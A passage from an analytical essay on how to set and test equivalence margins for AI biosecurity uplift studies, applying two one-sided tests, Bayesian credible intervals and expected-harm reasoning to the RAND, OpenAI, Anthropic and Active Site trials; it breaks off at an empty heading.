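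Both figures are below 2.8, but Anthropic cleared only Sonnet 4. It decided that Opus 4 was too close to the limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. That was the right way to use a margin, because the true uplift could be well above the estimate. Anthropic reports average scores of 25 ± 13 percent for the control group, 42 ± 11 percent for Sonnet 4 and 63 ± 13 percent for Opus 4. If the ± values are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95 percent interval for uplift extends to about 2.7 times for Sonnet 4 and almost 4 times for Opus 4.

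*Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the fivefold limit was flawed because five times the comparison group's score of 25 percent is 125 percent. Even perfect plans would have been only a fourfold uplift, so no model could have reached the level that Anthropic considered significantly risky. The limit of 2.8 times was reachable, since it was equivalent to a score of 70 percent.

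Anthropic's current policy does not include these numbers, and Anthropic writes there that it cannot yet be highly specific about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. By July 2026, Anthropic was treating its model Claude Opus 5 as having reached the threshold for non-novel weapons, but not the higher one for novel weapons. The higher threshold concerns a well-resourced team that could use a model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of a few hundred, so a margin for novices' success rate is of little use for judging that risk.

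### Ratios and differences

Suppose a model raises the success rate from 1 percent to 3 percent, which is a risk ratio of 3 and a risk difference of 2 percentage points. This uplift is too large if the margin is a doubling, but negligible if the margin is 5 percentage points. The verdicts reverse for a rise from 40 to 60 percent, which is a ratio of only 1.5 but a difference of 20 points.

The ratio is the better scale when many people might each make an attempt with a small chance of success. If 100 people try in a year, a rise from 1 to 3 percent increases the expected number of successes from one to three, and the chance of at least one success from 63 to 95 percent. The expected number triples however many people try, which helps because nobody knows how many would. With an equivalence margin of 5 percentage points, this tripling would count as negligible, as would a rise from 1 to almost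 6 percent.

The difference in success probability is a suitable measure when the threat is a single capable group, such as a state program, making one serious attempt. If a model raises that group's chance of success from 40 to 60 percent, the probability of a catastrophe rises by 20 percentage points, though the increase looks modest as a ratio of 1.5. A rise from 0.01 to 0.05 percent is fivefold but adds only 0.04 percentage points.

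A ratio of success rates is undefined if nobody in the internet-only group succeeds, which is a real possibility with hard tasks. Ratios also make little sense for average scores on scales with an arbitrary starting point. RAND's scale starts at 1, so a rise from 2 to 4 is a doubling. If the scale started at 0, the same improvement would be a rise from 1 to 3, which is a tripling.

Ratios also multiply across steps. If a project has five independent steps and a person has a 50 percent chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. Raising each step to 60 percent raises the total to about 8 percent. Improving every step by a factor of 1.2 thus improves the whole by a factor of about 2.5, so a ratio margin for a single step has to be much tighter than one for the whole process.

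### Working back from expected harm

A margin can also be based on how much harm someone is willing to risk, which requires an estimate of how a study's result relates to harm in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for such estimates in a survey about a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey. The 77 respondents were 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

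Before the results were known, the median respondent predicted that 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 percent, while superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 percent.

Respondents also estimated the probability that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 percent. Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

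The researchers also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet-only group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If half of participants succeeded, the median estimate was 1.3 percent.

These answers are enough to calculate a margin. An uplift of 20 percentage points corresponded to 0.4 points of additional outbreak risk, or 0.02 points of risk for each point of uplift. Suppose a regulator will accept an increase in risk of at most 0.1 points, from 0.3 to 0.4 percent. Dividing 0.1 by 0.02 gives a margin of 5 percentage points, so the success rate could rise from 5 to 10 percent. If an outbreak would kill 100,000 people, that increase in risk adds 100 expected deaths in that year. If the regulator would accept only 20, the margin would fall to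 1 point.

Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times was for scores on written plans. Applying it to laboratory success rates would allow a rise from 5 to 14 percent. At the same 0.02 points of risk per point of uplift, that 9-point rise would mean about 180 expected deaths a year.

These figures depend heavily on judgment, because the regulator's limit reflects values and the conversion rate comes from forecasts that varied widely. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the outbreak risk at 0.005 percent or less and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold range. Estimates were much closer together in the second survey, but respondents had by then seen one another's forecasts, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

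Respondents' reaction to the real result also implies a different conversion rate. The AI group's success rate was 22 points below the median forecast, but the median estimate of outbreak risk fell by only 0.1 points. At 0.02 points of risk per point of success, the estimate would have fallen by about 0.4, more than its original value of 0.3. If the real revision is the better guide, the regulator's margin would be about 22 points instead of 5. The two cases are not strictly comparable, because one concerns a trial in 2025 and the other an imagined trial in 2026, but a fourfold difference is a reason not to treat either margin as precise.

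Another problem with the hypothetical question is that a respondent who imagines a trial with a fivefold uplift probably also imagines AI that is more capable in other ways, and some of the extra risk may come from those abilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, an earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, shows how much risk estimates depend on the scenario. The median expert again started from an annual risk of 0.3 percent, for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, but raised it to 1.5 percent if models had several specific abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

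Dividing the problem into parts makes the judgments easier to examine. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research organization GovAI, uses a six-parameter model that separates bioterrorism into stages. It draws on past cases, comparisons with other fields, forecasts and expert interviews. A critic can dispute one parameter, such as the number of people who attempt an attack, without rejecting the whole estimate. Expected harm is the best basis for a margin, despite its uncertainty, because it is the only one of these approaches that shows how much harm the margin permits. It would be sensible to publish a range of margins with the assumptions behind each.

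### Whether any uplift is negligible

Some people will object that no uplift is negligible when the possible harm is a pandemic. The calculation above gives this objection some force. Even one percentage point of uplift corresponds to 20 expected deaths a year, so it would be a mistake to call it negligible because it looks small on a chart.

A margin of zero would make uplift studies useless for showing that a model is safe. A study shows that uplift is below a margin only if the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval is below that margin. If a model makes no difference, the upper end will be above zero 97.5 percent of the time, however many people take part, so a harmless model would almost always fail.

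A company that releases a model after a null result has accepted whatever uplift the study could not exclude, even if it never states a limit. OpenAI explicitly accepts some residual risk, and writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. That policy rightly places the burden of proof on showing that a model has not crossed the threshold, but the threshold must still be definite enough for that to be shown.

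The objection is better understood as an argument for a small margin, and small margins require large studies. If 5 percent of people succeed without AI and the model makes no difference, showing that uplift is below 5 percentage points would take about 470 volunteers (with 80 percent power and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level). Showing that it is below 1 point would take nearly 12,000, more than twice as many as in the largest study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees. If society will not accept more than a 1-point uplift, a study of realistic size cannot show that a model's uplift is low enough, and the case for releasing the model has to rest on safeguards or other evidence.

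Who sets the margin also matters, since the people who would die in an outbreak are mostly not the ones who profit from the model. Anthropic itself thinks it is probably best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Those third parties would also be well placed to set the margin before the developer runs the study.

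## Testing whether uplift is below a set limit

An equivalence test can check whether the data rule out an uplift as large as a chosen margin. In his critique of OpenAI's study, Marcus remarked that logically nobody can prove a null hypothesis, only reject one. Lakens (2017) agrees in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, that no study can show an effect to be exactly zero. The null hypothesis in an equivalence test is instead that the uplift is at least as large as the margin, which data can reject.

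The two invented studies with 16 and 1,600 participants both had a p-value of 0.6, but they give very different results on this test. Suppose the margin is 5 points on the 100-point scale. The larger study observed an uplift of 0.5 points with a standard error of 1, so its estimate is 4.5 standard errors below the margin. If the true uplift were 5 points, an estimate that low would occur about three times in a million. The smaller study observed an uplift of 5 points. If the true uplift were also 5 points, half of all repeats of the study would give an estimate at least as low, so p = 0.5 and the study provides no evidence that the uplift is below the margin.

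### The two one-sided tests procedure

The standard method comes from drug regulation. A generic drug's maker must show that the drug delivers about as much active ingredient into the blood as the original. Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, set out how to test this in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987). He insisted that experts in medicine and pharmacology, not statisticians, should choose the margins for an acceptable difference.

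In the terms of an uplift study, let d be the observed uplift, SE its standard error and M the margin. The null hypothesis is that the true uplift is either M or more, or −M or less. The procedure tests the two halves separately:

- t (upper) = (M − d) / SE, the number of standard errors by which the estimate falls short of the upper margin
- t (lower) = (d + M) / SE, the number of standard errors by which it exceeds the lower margin

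Researchers compare each of the two test statistics with a critical value, t*, that chance alone would exceed 5 percent of the time. This value is 1.645 in a very large study and rises as the sample shrinks. They conclude that the groups are equivalent only if both statistics exceed t*, and the p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

A 90 percent confidence interval, which runs from d − t* × SE to d + t* × SE, gives the same test. The upper statistic exceeds t* exactly when the interval's upper end is below M, and the lower statistic exceeds t* exactly when its lower end is above −M. Both tests therefore pass exactly when the whole interval lies between the margins. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each end leaves out 5 percent. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5 percent, since the true uplift cannot be both above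 the upper margin and below the lower one.

Lakens works through an attempt to replicate a finding that exposure to organic food makes people judge others more harshly. The 95 people in the control group gave an average rating of 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and the 89 who had seen organic food gave 5.22. With a margin of 0.384 points, the two test statistics are 3.14 and 2.69, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.004. The replication therefore ruled out any effect larger than about 0.4 points, which is a stronger conclusion than not finding an effect.

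Schuirmann compared his procedure with what he called the power approach, which had long been standard for generic drugs. Under that approach, a company declared two drugs equivalent if the difference was not significant and the study had an estimated 80 percent power to detect a difference as large as the margin. In one of Schuirmann's examples, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. The drugs count as equivalent under the power approach if the standard error is 6, but not if a more precise study finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, because the difference is then significant.

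The two one-sided tests give the sensible answers. The less precise study's 90 percent interval, about −1 to 21, crosses the margin, while the more precise study's, about 6 to 14, does not. Schuirmann also found that many users of the power approach assumed it would wrongly declare equivalence at most 5 percent of the time, but in fairly large studies the rate could reach 12 percent.

### Why safety needs only the upper side

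For a safety claim, researchers can drop the lower test, because a model that makes would-be attackers less competent is not a biosecurity problem. They only need to check whether the upper bound, d + t* × SE, is below the margin. A generic drug needs both tests because it can fail by delivering too much or too little.

The non-inferiority trial in medicine is a close parallel. It tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. Companies run these trials when the new treatment has some other advantage, such as a lower price or fewer side effects, and it is not a problem if the treatment also works better. An uplift study tests in the opposite direction, because the harm comes from an increase in performance.

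The two kinds of study can also both favor the sponsor when participants don't use the treatment. Patients who skip their pills make the groups in a drug trial more alike, which hurts a company trying to show a benefit but helps one trying to show non-inferiority. Participants who have access to a model but ignore it likewise help a developer trying to show low uplift, and some of OpenAI's participants with access to GPT-4 never used it. Lakens sees this as a basic asymmetry between showing an effect and showing that any effect is too small to matter, since a badly run experiment can easily produce the second result. He recommends publishing all the materials so that others can judge the design, and repeating the study independently.

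Dropping the lower test also has a drawback, because it allows very noisy studies to pass. If the standard error is as large as the margin, for example, no estimate can pass both tests. But a sufficiently negative estimate can pass the upper test alone, and this would happen about 26 percent of the time if the model made no difference. The upper test is still valid, since the chance of wrongly clearing a model whose uplift equals the margin stays at 5 percent, but a pass that depends on an implausibly negative estimate deserves suspicion.

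Researchers must also choose what risk of error to accept. In tests of generic drugs, they accept 5 percent on each side, which corresponds to a 90 percent interval. In non-inferiority trials, they usually accept only 2.5 percent, which corresponds to the upper end of a 95 percent interval. The stricter level seems better suited to biological risk, where false reassurance is the more harmful mistake. The calculations below use 5 percent, as Schuirmann did, and include the 2.5 percent result where it changes the conclusion.

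### An upper bound from RAND's 12 scores

Mouton and colleagues published every team's viability score, so anyone can calculate an upper bound from their data.

1. The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30 points and the four internet-only teams 3.52, so the observed uplift is −0.22.
2. The standard deviation was 0.99 points among the teams with a model and 0.58 among the internet-only teams. Welch's formula gives a standard error of √(0.99²/8 + 0.58²/4) = 0.457.
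3. The critical value depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how much information there is about the size of the noise. Welch's formula gives about 9.5, for which t* is 1.82.
4. The 90 percent interval is therefore −0.22 ± 1.82 × 0.457, or from about −1.05 to 0.61 points.

The upper bound on uplift is 0.61 points. With a margin of 1 point, the upper statistic is (1 + 0.22)/0.457 = 2.68 and p is about 0.01, so the data exclude an uplift of 1 point or more. With a margin of 0.5 points, the statistic is 1.58 and p is about 0.07, so the data do not exclude an uplift of 0.5 points.

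The data from RAND's study would fail the full two-sided procedure with a margin of 1 point, because the lower end of the interval is just below −1 (p = 0.06). They therefore don't quite rule out that the models made plans more than a point worse. That possibility would matter to a regulator comparing two drugs, but not to a biosecurity official.

In their RAND report, Mouton and colleagues give differences and p-values but no intervals. The bound shows that the data are hard to reconcile with an average uplift much above 0.6 points. Adding 0.61 points to the internet-only average would bring a typical plan to 4.1, which still means multiple flaws on RAND's scale. The bound supports a stronger claim than "no significant difference", but it falls well short of supporting RAND's conclusion that attack planning was beyond the models' abilities.

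The power approach would have missed this because the study's minimum detectable effect was about 1.4 points, which by that standard made it too weak to assess a margin of 1 point. However, the study can assess that margin partly because of luck. If the observed uplift had been exactly zero with the same standard error, the upper bound would have been 0.83 points.

### How far to trust the RAND bound

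A matched analysis compares teams only within the same scenario, because some scenarios were harder than others. The two teams with a model averaged 0.78 points below the internet-only team in scenario 1, 0.15 below in scenario 2, 0.76 below in scenario 3 and 0.81 above in scenario 4. The mean of these four differences is again −0.22. Its standard error falls to 0.37, but t* rises to 2.35 because there are only four differences, so the upper bound is 0.66.

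Both calculations assume that scores roughly follow a normal distribution, which 12 teams are too few to check. A permutation test avoids this assumption by relying on the random assignment of teams. Suppose that a model adds exactly 1 point to any team's score. Subtracting 1 from the eight scores with a model then shows what those teams would have scored without one. In each of the four scenarios, any of the three teams could have been the internet-only team, so there were 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible assignments. Only three of them, including the real one, produce a gap at least as unfavorable to the models as the one RAND observed, so the p-value is 3/81, or about 0.04. Repeating the calculation for other uplifts gives an upper bound of 0.59 points.

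| Method | p-value, margin of 1 point | p-value, margin of 0.5 points | Upper bound at the 5 percent level | Upper bound at the 2.5 percent level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welch | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Matched scenarios | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Permutation | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 1.01 |

At the 5 percent level, the three methods agree closely, so the bound of about 0.6 points does not depend on the scores being normally distributed. They agree less well at the 2.5 percent level, where the permutation test no longer excludes an uplift of 1 point. The stricter level depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, which is hard to estimate with so few teams.

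The bound also depends heavily on individual scenarios. Leaving out scenario 4, where Mouton and colleagues suspect that the internet-only team underperformed, lowers the matched bound from 0.66 to about 0.05. Leaving out any one of the other three raises it to about 1.3. Some of that rise comes from having three differences instead of four, but the bound still changes too much with a single scenario to be a firm basis for a decision.

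The 0.61 bound is also limited because it applies to the average effect of two different models. LLM A's teams did slightly better than the internet-only teams and LLM B's did worse, so pooling them lets LLM B's poor results offset LLM A's better ones. The upper bound is 0.29 points for LLM B alone and 1.57 for LLM A alone. A gain of 1.57 points would bring an average plan above 5. Anyone deciding whether to release LLM A would need that model's bound, which gives little reassurance.

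### Upper bounds for OpenAI's experts

The calculation for OpenAI's study requires the standard deviation of the experts' accuracy scores, averaged over the five tasks. The text of OpenAI's report gives averages but not standard deviations, though the raw data can be downloaded. The table shows the results for three plausible standard deviations, with 25 experts in each group and an observed uplift of 0.88 points.

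| Assumed standard deviation | Standard error | 90 percent interval for uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.28 | 0.41 to 1.35 |
| 1.5 points | 0.42 | 0.17 to 1.59 |
| 2 points | 0.57 | −0.07 to 1.83 |

OpenAI says in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant without a correction. If the footnote refers to the experts and to the same one-sided t-test that OpenAI used elsewhere, the lower end of the 90 percent interval must be above zero. The interval is symmetric around 0.88, so its upper end must be below 1.76. That rules out the last row of the table, but the upper end could still be nearly twice the observed uplift.

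Even the lowest upper bound in the table, 1.35 points, is too high to support the claim of "at most a mild uplift". With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the data are compatible with a gain that would raise an answer's score from 6.5 to above 8, the level that OpenAI treated as a cause for concern. In that case, a test against a margin of 1 point gives p = 0.39. If the observed uplift had stayed the same, the test could not have passed with any margin below 0.88 points, however many experts had taken part.

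Counting how many people reached a score of 8 does not help, because on the task that Marcus singled out, the upper bound on the increase in the experts' success rate is about 28 percentage points (Newcombe's method, 5 percent level).

The students' results are more reassuring. Their observed uplift was 0.25 points. If the standard deviation was 1.5, the upper bound would be 0.96, just low enough to exclude an uplift of 1 point. OpenAI described the results for both groups as not statistically significant, but only the students' result could plausibly support a claim that uplift was below 1 point. That claim would apply only to the standard version of GPT-4, with its safeguards in place.

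Marcus proposed repeating the study with more experts and a single preregistered test, with no Bonferroni correction. That would be an improvement, but if it tests only whether uplift differs from zero, another null result would be as hard to interpret as the first, so the registered plan should also state a margin.

### Several tasks or several models

OpenAI's correction for 50 comparisons raised the threshold for finding uplift. Corrections work differently in a test meant to show that uplift is small, and whether one is needed depends on the claim.

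Suppose a developer wants to claim that uplift is below the margin on each of five tasks. It can test each task at the 5 percent level and make the claim only if all five pass, with no correction for multiple testing. If the claim is false, uplift is at or above the margin on at least one task, and the test for that task has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The chance that all five pass cannot be higher than that. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because the claim is that all the statements hold (an intersection), while the null hypothesis is that at least one of them fails (a union). Schuirmann's procedure is an intersection-union test with two statements.

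On RAND's two component scores, the observed uplift was −0.75 points for biological feasibility, with an upper bound of 0.75, and 0.31 points for operational feasibility, with an upper bound of 0.98. The p-values against a margin of 1 point are about 0.03 and 0.047. Both are below 0.05, so the data support the claim that the models on average raised neither score by a full point. A Bonferroni correction would have blocked this claim unnecessarily by lowering the threshold to 0.025.

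The same rule is hard to meet when one outcome is uncertain. We can't claim that both of RAND's models were below a 1-point margin on viability, because LLM A does not pass (p = 0.13). Its upper bound on operational feasibility alone is about 1.9 points. Each extra outcome also gives a harmless model another chance to fail. If each of five independent tests had an 80 percent chance of passing, all five would pass only 33 percent of the time. The chance of passing all five is higher when the same people do every task, because their scores tend to rise and fall together.

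A claim that uplift is below the margin on at least one task does need a correction for multiple tests. If five independent tasks all have uplift equal to the margin and each is tested at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. Developers are unlikely to make such a claim openly, but they make it implicitly if they run several tests and publicize the most favorable result. For example, someone who picked LLM B after seeing RAND's results could quote its upper bound of 0.29 points. Correcting for the choice between two models means testing at the 2.5 percent level, which raises the bound to 0.51 points.

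OpenAI's Bonferroni correction is meant for the opposite kind of claim, that GPT-4 helped on at least one measure or task. It makes null results more common, whereas a stricter threshold in an equivalence test makes it harder to declare a model safe. If OpenAI had tested whether uplift was below a margin on all five tasks, the dispute with Marcus about the correction would not have arisen.

A test of total accuracy, as Marcus suggested, measures the average uplift across tasks but not how that uplift is distributed. An average uplift of 0.88 points could come from gains of about 0.9 on every task or from a gain of 4.4 on one task and none on the rest. If that one task is the step that usually stops people, a bound on the average is a poor measure of the danger. Researchers who worry about a particular step need a separate bound for it.

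### Common errors

Setting the margin after seeing the data is the most damaging mistake. The half-point and 1-point margins used above have this problem, because RAND published no margin and its scores have been public since 2024. The tests show how the method works, but the models in RAND's study did not pass a safety test set in advance. When the margin is set late, the upper bound is more useful than the verdict, because readers can compare it with whatever margin they think is right. For the same reason, Lakens asks researchers who claim equivalence in an abstract to state the margins there too.

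Lakens also suggests that psychologists with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. By his calculation, a study with 100 people in each group could use a margin of 0.41 standard deviations. With 25 in each group, as in OpenAI's expert cohort, the margin would be about 0.85. He accepts that a very wide margin shows how little a small study can rule out. That may be enough in psychology, where others can run a larger study later. As a safety rule, it would be perverse, because a company could get a wider margin by recruiting fewer people.

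Another error is to set the margin in standard deviations and then estimate the standard deviation from a handful of scores. In RAND's study, a margin of 0.8 standard deviations equals 0.47 points if the standard deviation comes from the internet-only teams, and the upper bound of 0.61 is too high to pass the test. The same data pass if the standard deviation comes from the teams with a model, because the margin is then 0.80 points. With four internet-only teams, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.2 points (a 95 percent interval, assuming normal scores), so the size of the margin in points is uncertain by more than a factor of six. Lakens recommends setting the margin in raw points if researchers do not want it to vary this way.

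People can also misread a failed equivalence test as proof of uplift. Schuirmann warns that failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true, and that a later study of the same products could still establish equivalence. RAND's data fail the test against a margin of half a point, but the best estimate from those data is that the models made plans slightly worse. A study shows that uplift exceeds a margin only if the lower end of its interval is above that margin.

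Running an ordinary significance test alongside the equivalence test prevents much of this confusion. Lakens describes four possible combinations of results. With a margin of 1 point, RAND's pooled result is not significantly different from zero and is demonstrably below the margin, so any uplift was probably small. With a margin of half a point, it is no longer demonstrably below the margin, and Lakens calls such a result undetermined. OpenAI's experts, if the footnote refers to them, showed an uplift that was significant in a single uncorrected test but not demonstrably below 1 point. The fourth combination, a significant uplift that is demonstrably below the margin, usually requires a large study. It shows that the uplift is real but smaller than the amount someone had agreed to accept, though many people would report it as evidence that a model is dangerous.

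## Estimating uplift with Bayesian models

RAND's data gave p = 0.07 in an equivalence test with a margin of half a point. A regulator would probably rather know the probability that the uplift exceeds half a point, which is not what the p-value measures. Bayesian estimation gives that probability, but it needs an extra assumption about which uplifts were plausible before the study.

### From prior to posterior

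The extra assumption is the prior. The likelihood measures how well each possible uplift predicts the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the posterior.

The invented study with 100 volunteers had an observed uplift of 4 points and a standard error of 4 points. The likelihood is highest at a true uplift of 4 points. It is 61 percent as high at zero, one standard error away, and 14 percent as high at 12 points, two standard errors away. If an analyst thought before the study that the uplift was probably less than 10 points in either direction, a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 would express that belief.

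When the prior and the likelihood are both normal, so is the posterior. Its mean is an average of the prior mean and the observed uplift, weighted by how precise each one is:

- Weight of the data: 1/4² = 0.0625
- Weight of the prior: 1/5² = 0.04
- Posterior mean: (0.0625 × 4 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.1025 = 2.4 points
- Posterior standard deviation: 1/√0.1025 = 3.1 points

The 95 percent credible interval for uplift here runs from −3.7 to 8.6 points. Anyone who accepts the prior can conclude that the true uplift has a 95 percent posterior probability of lying in this range. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

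The posterior also gives the probability that the uplift exceeds a margin, which is 21 percent for a margin of 5 points. The table shows the same calculation for the two other invented studies and for a flat prior, which treats every possible uplift as equally plausible.

| Study | Observed uplift | Standard error | Probability of uplift above 5 points, analyst's prior | Probability of uplift above 5 points, flat prior |
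|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 participants | 5 points | 10 points | 19 percent | 50 percent |
| 100 participants | 4 points | 4 points | 21 percent | 40 percent |
| 1,600 participants | 0.5 points | 1 point | Below 0.001 percent | Below 0.001 percent |

The analyst's prior gave a 16 percent chance of an uplift above 5 points. After the study with 16 participants, the analyst could report "only a 19 percent chance". Readers could mistake this for a finding, but almost all of the reassurance comes from the prior. The data from the large study outweigh either prior. A Bayesian report on a null result should therefore give the probability of exceeding the margin both before and after the data.

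With a flat prior and normally distributed estimates, the posterior probability of exceeding the margin equals the p-value from the equivalence test. Someone with a flat prior could therefore read RAND's p-value of 0.07 as roughly a 7 percent chance that the uplift was above half a point. But a flat prior makes an uplift of 50 points as plausible as one of 5, which hardly anyone believes.

### The region of practical equivalence

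Judging whether an uplift is negligible requires a decision rule as well as a posterior distribution. *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* (Kruschke, 2018) describes one such rule. The researcher first defines a region of practical equivalence, the range of effects too small to matter, and then finds the 95 percent highest-density interval, a credible interval in which every value has a higher probability density than any value outside it. If the whole interval lies inside the region, the researcher accepts that there is no effect for practical purposes. If the whole interval lies outside the region, the researcher rejects that claim. Otherwise, the researcher withholds judgment.

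If effects from −5 to 5 points count as negligible, the study with 1,600 participants shows that any effect is negligible, because its credible interval under the analyst's prior runs from −1.4 to 2.4 points and lies entirely within that region. The interval for the study with 100 participants extends to 8.6 points, beyond the region, so its data are inconclusive. For a safety claim, the region needs no lower limit, for the same reason that an equivalence test needs only its upper side.

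The region's limits serve the same purpose as an equivalence test's margins, and *Making 'null effects' informative* uses ±9 millimeters for both in a worked example. The limits are as hard to choose as the margins. In an example about a drug meant to raise intelligence, Kruschke considers basing the limits on how much national income a change in IQ would predict. A margin for uplift can similarly be based on expected harm.

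Kruschke prefers to avoid yes-or-no decisions where possible because they discard most of the information in the posterior. The textbook chapter *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point (“Null”) Hypothesis* quotes his advice to report how much of the posterior lies inside the region for several widths of the region.

The rule also has a flaw that matters for risk ratios. Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, show that its conclusion can depend on the scale. In their fictional example, a hamster correctly identifies whether cheese is safe 32 times out of 47, and a success rate between 47 and 53 percent counts as guessing. On the probability scale, the highest-density interval runs from 0.54 to 0.80, so the rule rejects guessing. On the odds scale (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure),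 the interval runs from 1.02 to 3.61 and overlaps the guessing region of 0.89 to 1.13, so the rule is inconclusive on the same data.

This happens because stretching the scale changes probability density but not probability. Etz and colleagues suggest an interval that leaves out 2.5 percent of the posterior at each end. For a safety claim, it is simpler to report the probability that uplift exceeds the margin, which is the same on any scale.

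### The Active Site trial

Active Site's trial is a harder test of these methods than an invented example. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory skills. Most were undergraduates in science and technology subjects. They could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, and on average they went to 37.

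The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with no safety classifiers running. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended. For the internet-only group, firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI answers in search engines. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment, and nobody was allowed to study the tasks at home.

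Participants had the necessary equipment but few instructions. They tried a warm-up task in handling small volumes of liquid, three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) and a final task in measuring RNA. Scientists judged whether each sample met the criteria for success without knowing which group it came from. The primary outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks.

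Four people in the AI group succeeded at all three, compared with five in the internet-only group. The p-values in the table come from one-sided tests for a benefit from AI.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95 percent interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2 percent | 6.6 percent | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
| Handling liquids | 81.8 percent | 77.6 percent | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
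| Cell culture | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6 percent | 18.4 percent | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 18.2 percent | 11.8 percent | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4 percent | 6.6 percent | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

Cell culture showed the strongest sign of a benefit. Half of the AI group had succeeded by about day 31, and half of the internet-only group by about day 45. Among the 128 people who followed the study plan closely, the gap in success rates was 17 percentage points (p = 0.025). The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks because they held that each task measures a distinct skill. Without that correction, a single p-value of this size is modest evidence.

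Before learning who was in which group, the researchers replaced their planned statistical test with Fisher's exact test because there were so few successes. They also lowered the success threshold for virus production because participants had received less material than the original threshold required. Since they could not yet compare the groups, these changes are unlikely to have biased the result.

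### What the primary outcome rules out

The researchers had expected the tasks to be much easier. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet-only group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90 percent power. They also assumed that 58.5 percent of the internet-only group would assemble DNA and 42 percent would produce the virus, but only 18 and 12 percent did.

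The researchers later recalculated the trial's power using the internet-only group's actual success rate of 6.6 percent. Power was about 36 percent for an odds ratio of 2, which would raise the success rate to about 12 percent, and about 73 percent for an odds ratio of 3, which would raise it to about 17 percent. The researchers did not take these effect sizes from the result, so the calculation avoids the problem with observed power. It shows that the trial would probably have missed the effect of an AI model that almost doubled the success rate.

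The trial nevertheless ruled out a large absolute gain. Newcombe's method gives an upper bound on the risk difference of 5.4 percentage points at the 5 percent level and 6.9 points at the 2.5 percent level. Both are well below the 21.6 points that the trial was designed to detect and the 15-point gap between the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected. In a 2026 post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes that the implications of an uplift in a future trial, for example 15 points, would be easier to judge against this baseline. The data exclude an uplift of that size for these novices and the models of mid-2025, but they narrowly fail an equivalence test with the 5-point margin calculated earlier from expected harm.

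The same nine successes rule out much less on the ratio scale. The researchers planned for a risk ratio of 40.4/18.8 = 2.15, which lies inside the interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results differ between the two scales because success was so rare. If the true rate without AI was 4 percent, for example, doubling it would add only 4 percentage points, which is within the bound on the difference. The trial therefore offers some reassurance about a single well-organized attempt, but little about many people each making an attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

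A simple Bayesian analysis of the primary outcome gives a similar result. If every success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally plausible beforehand, for each group separately, the counts give about a 6 percent probability that AI raised the success rate by more than 5 percentage points and about a 7 percent probability that it more than doubled the rate. These priors are crude because they treat the two groups' success rates as unrelated and a 90 percent success rate for novices as just as likely as 10 percent.

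### Combining the five tasks

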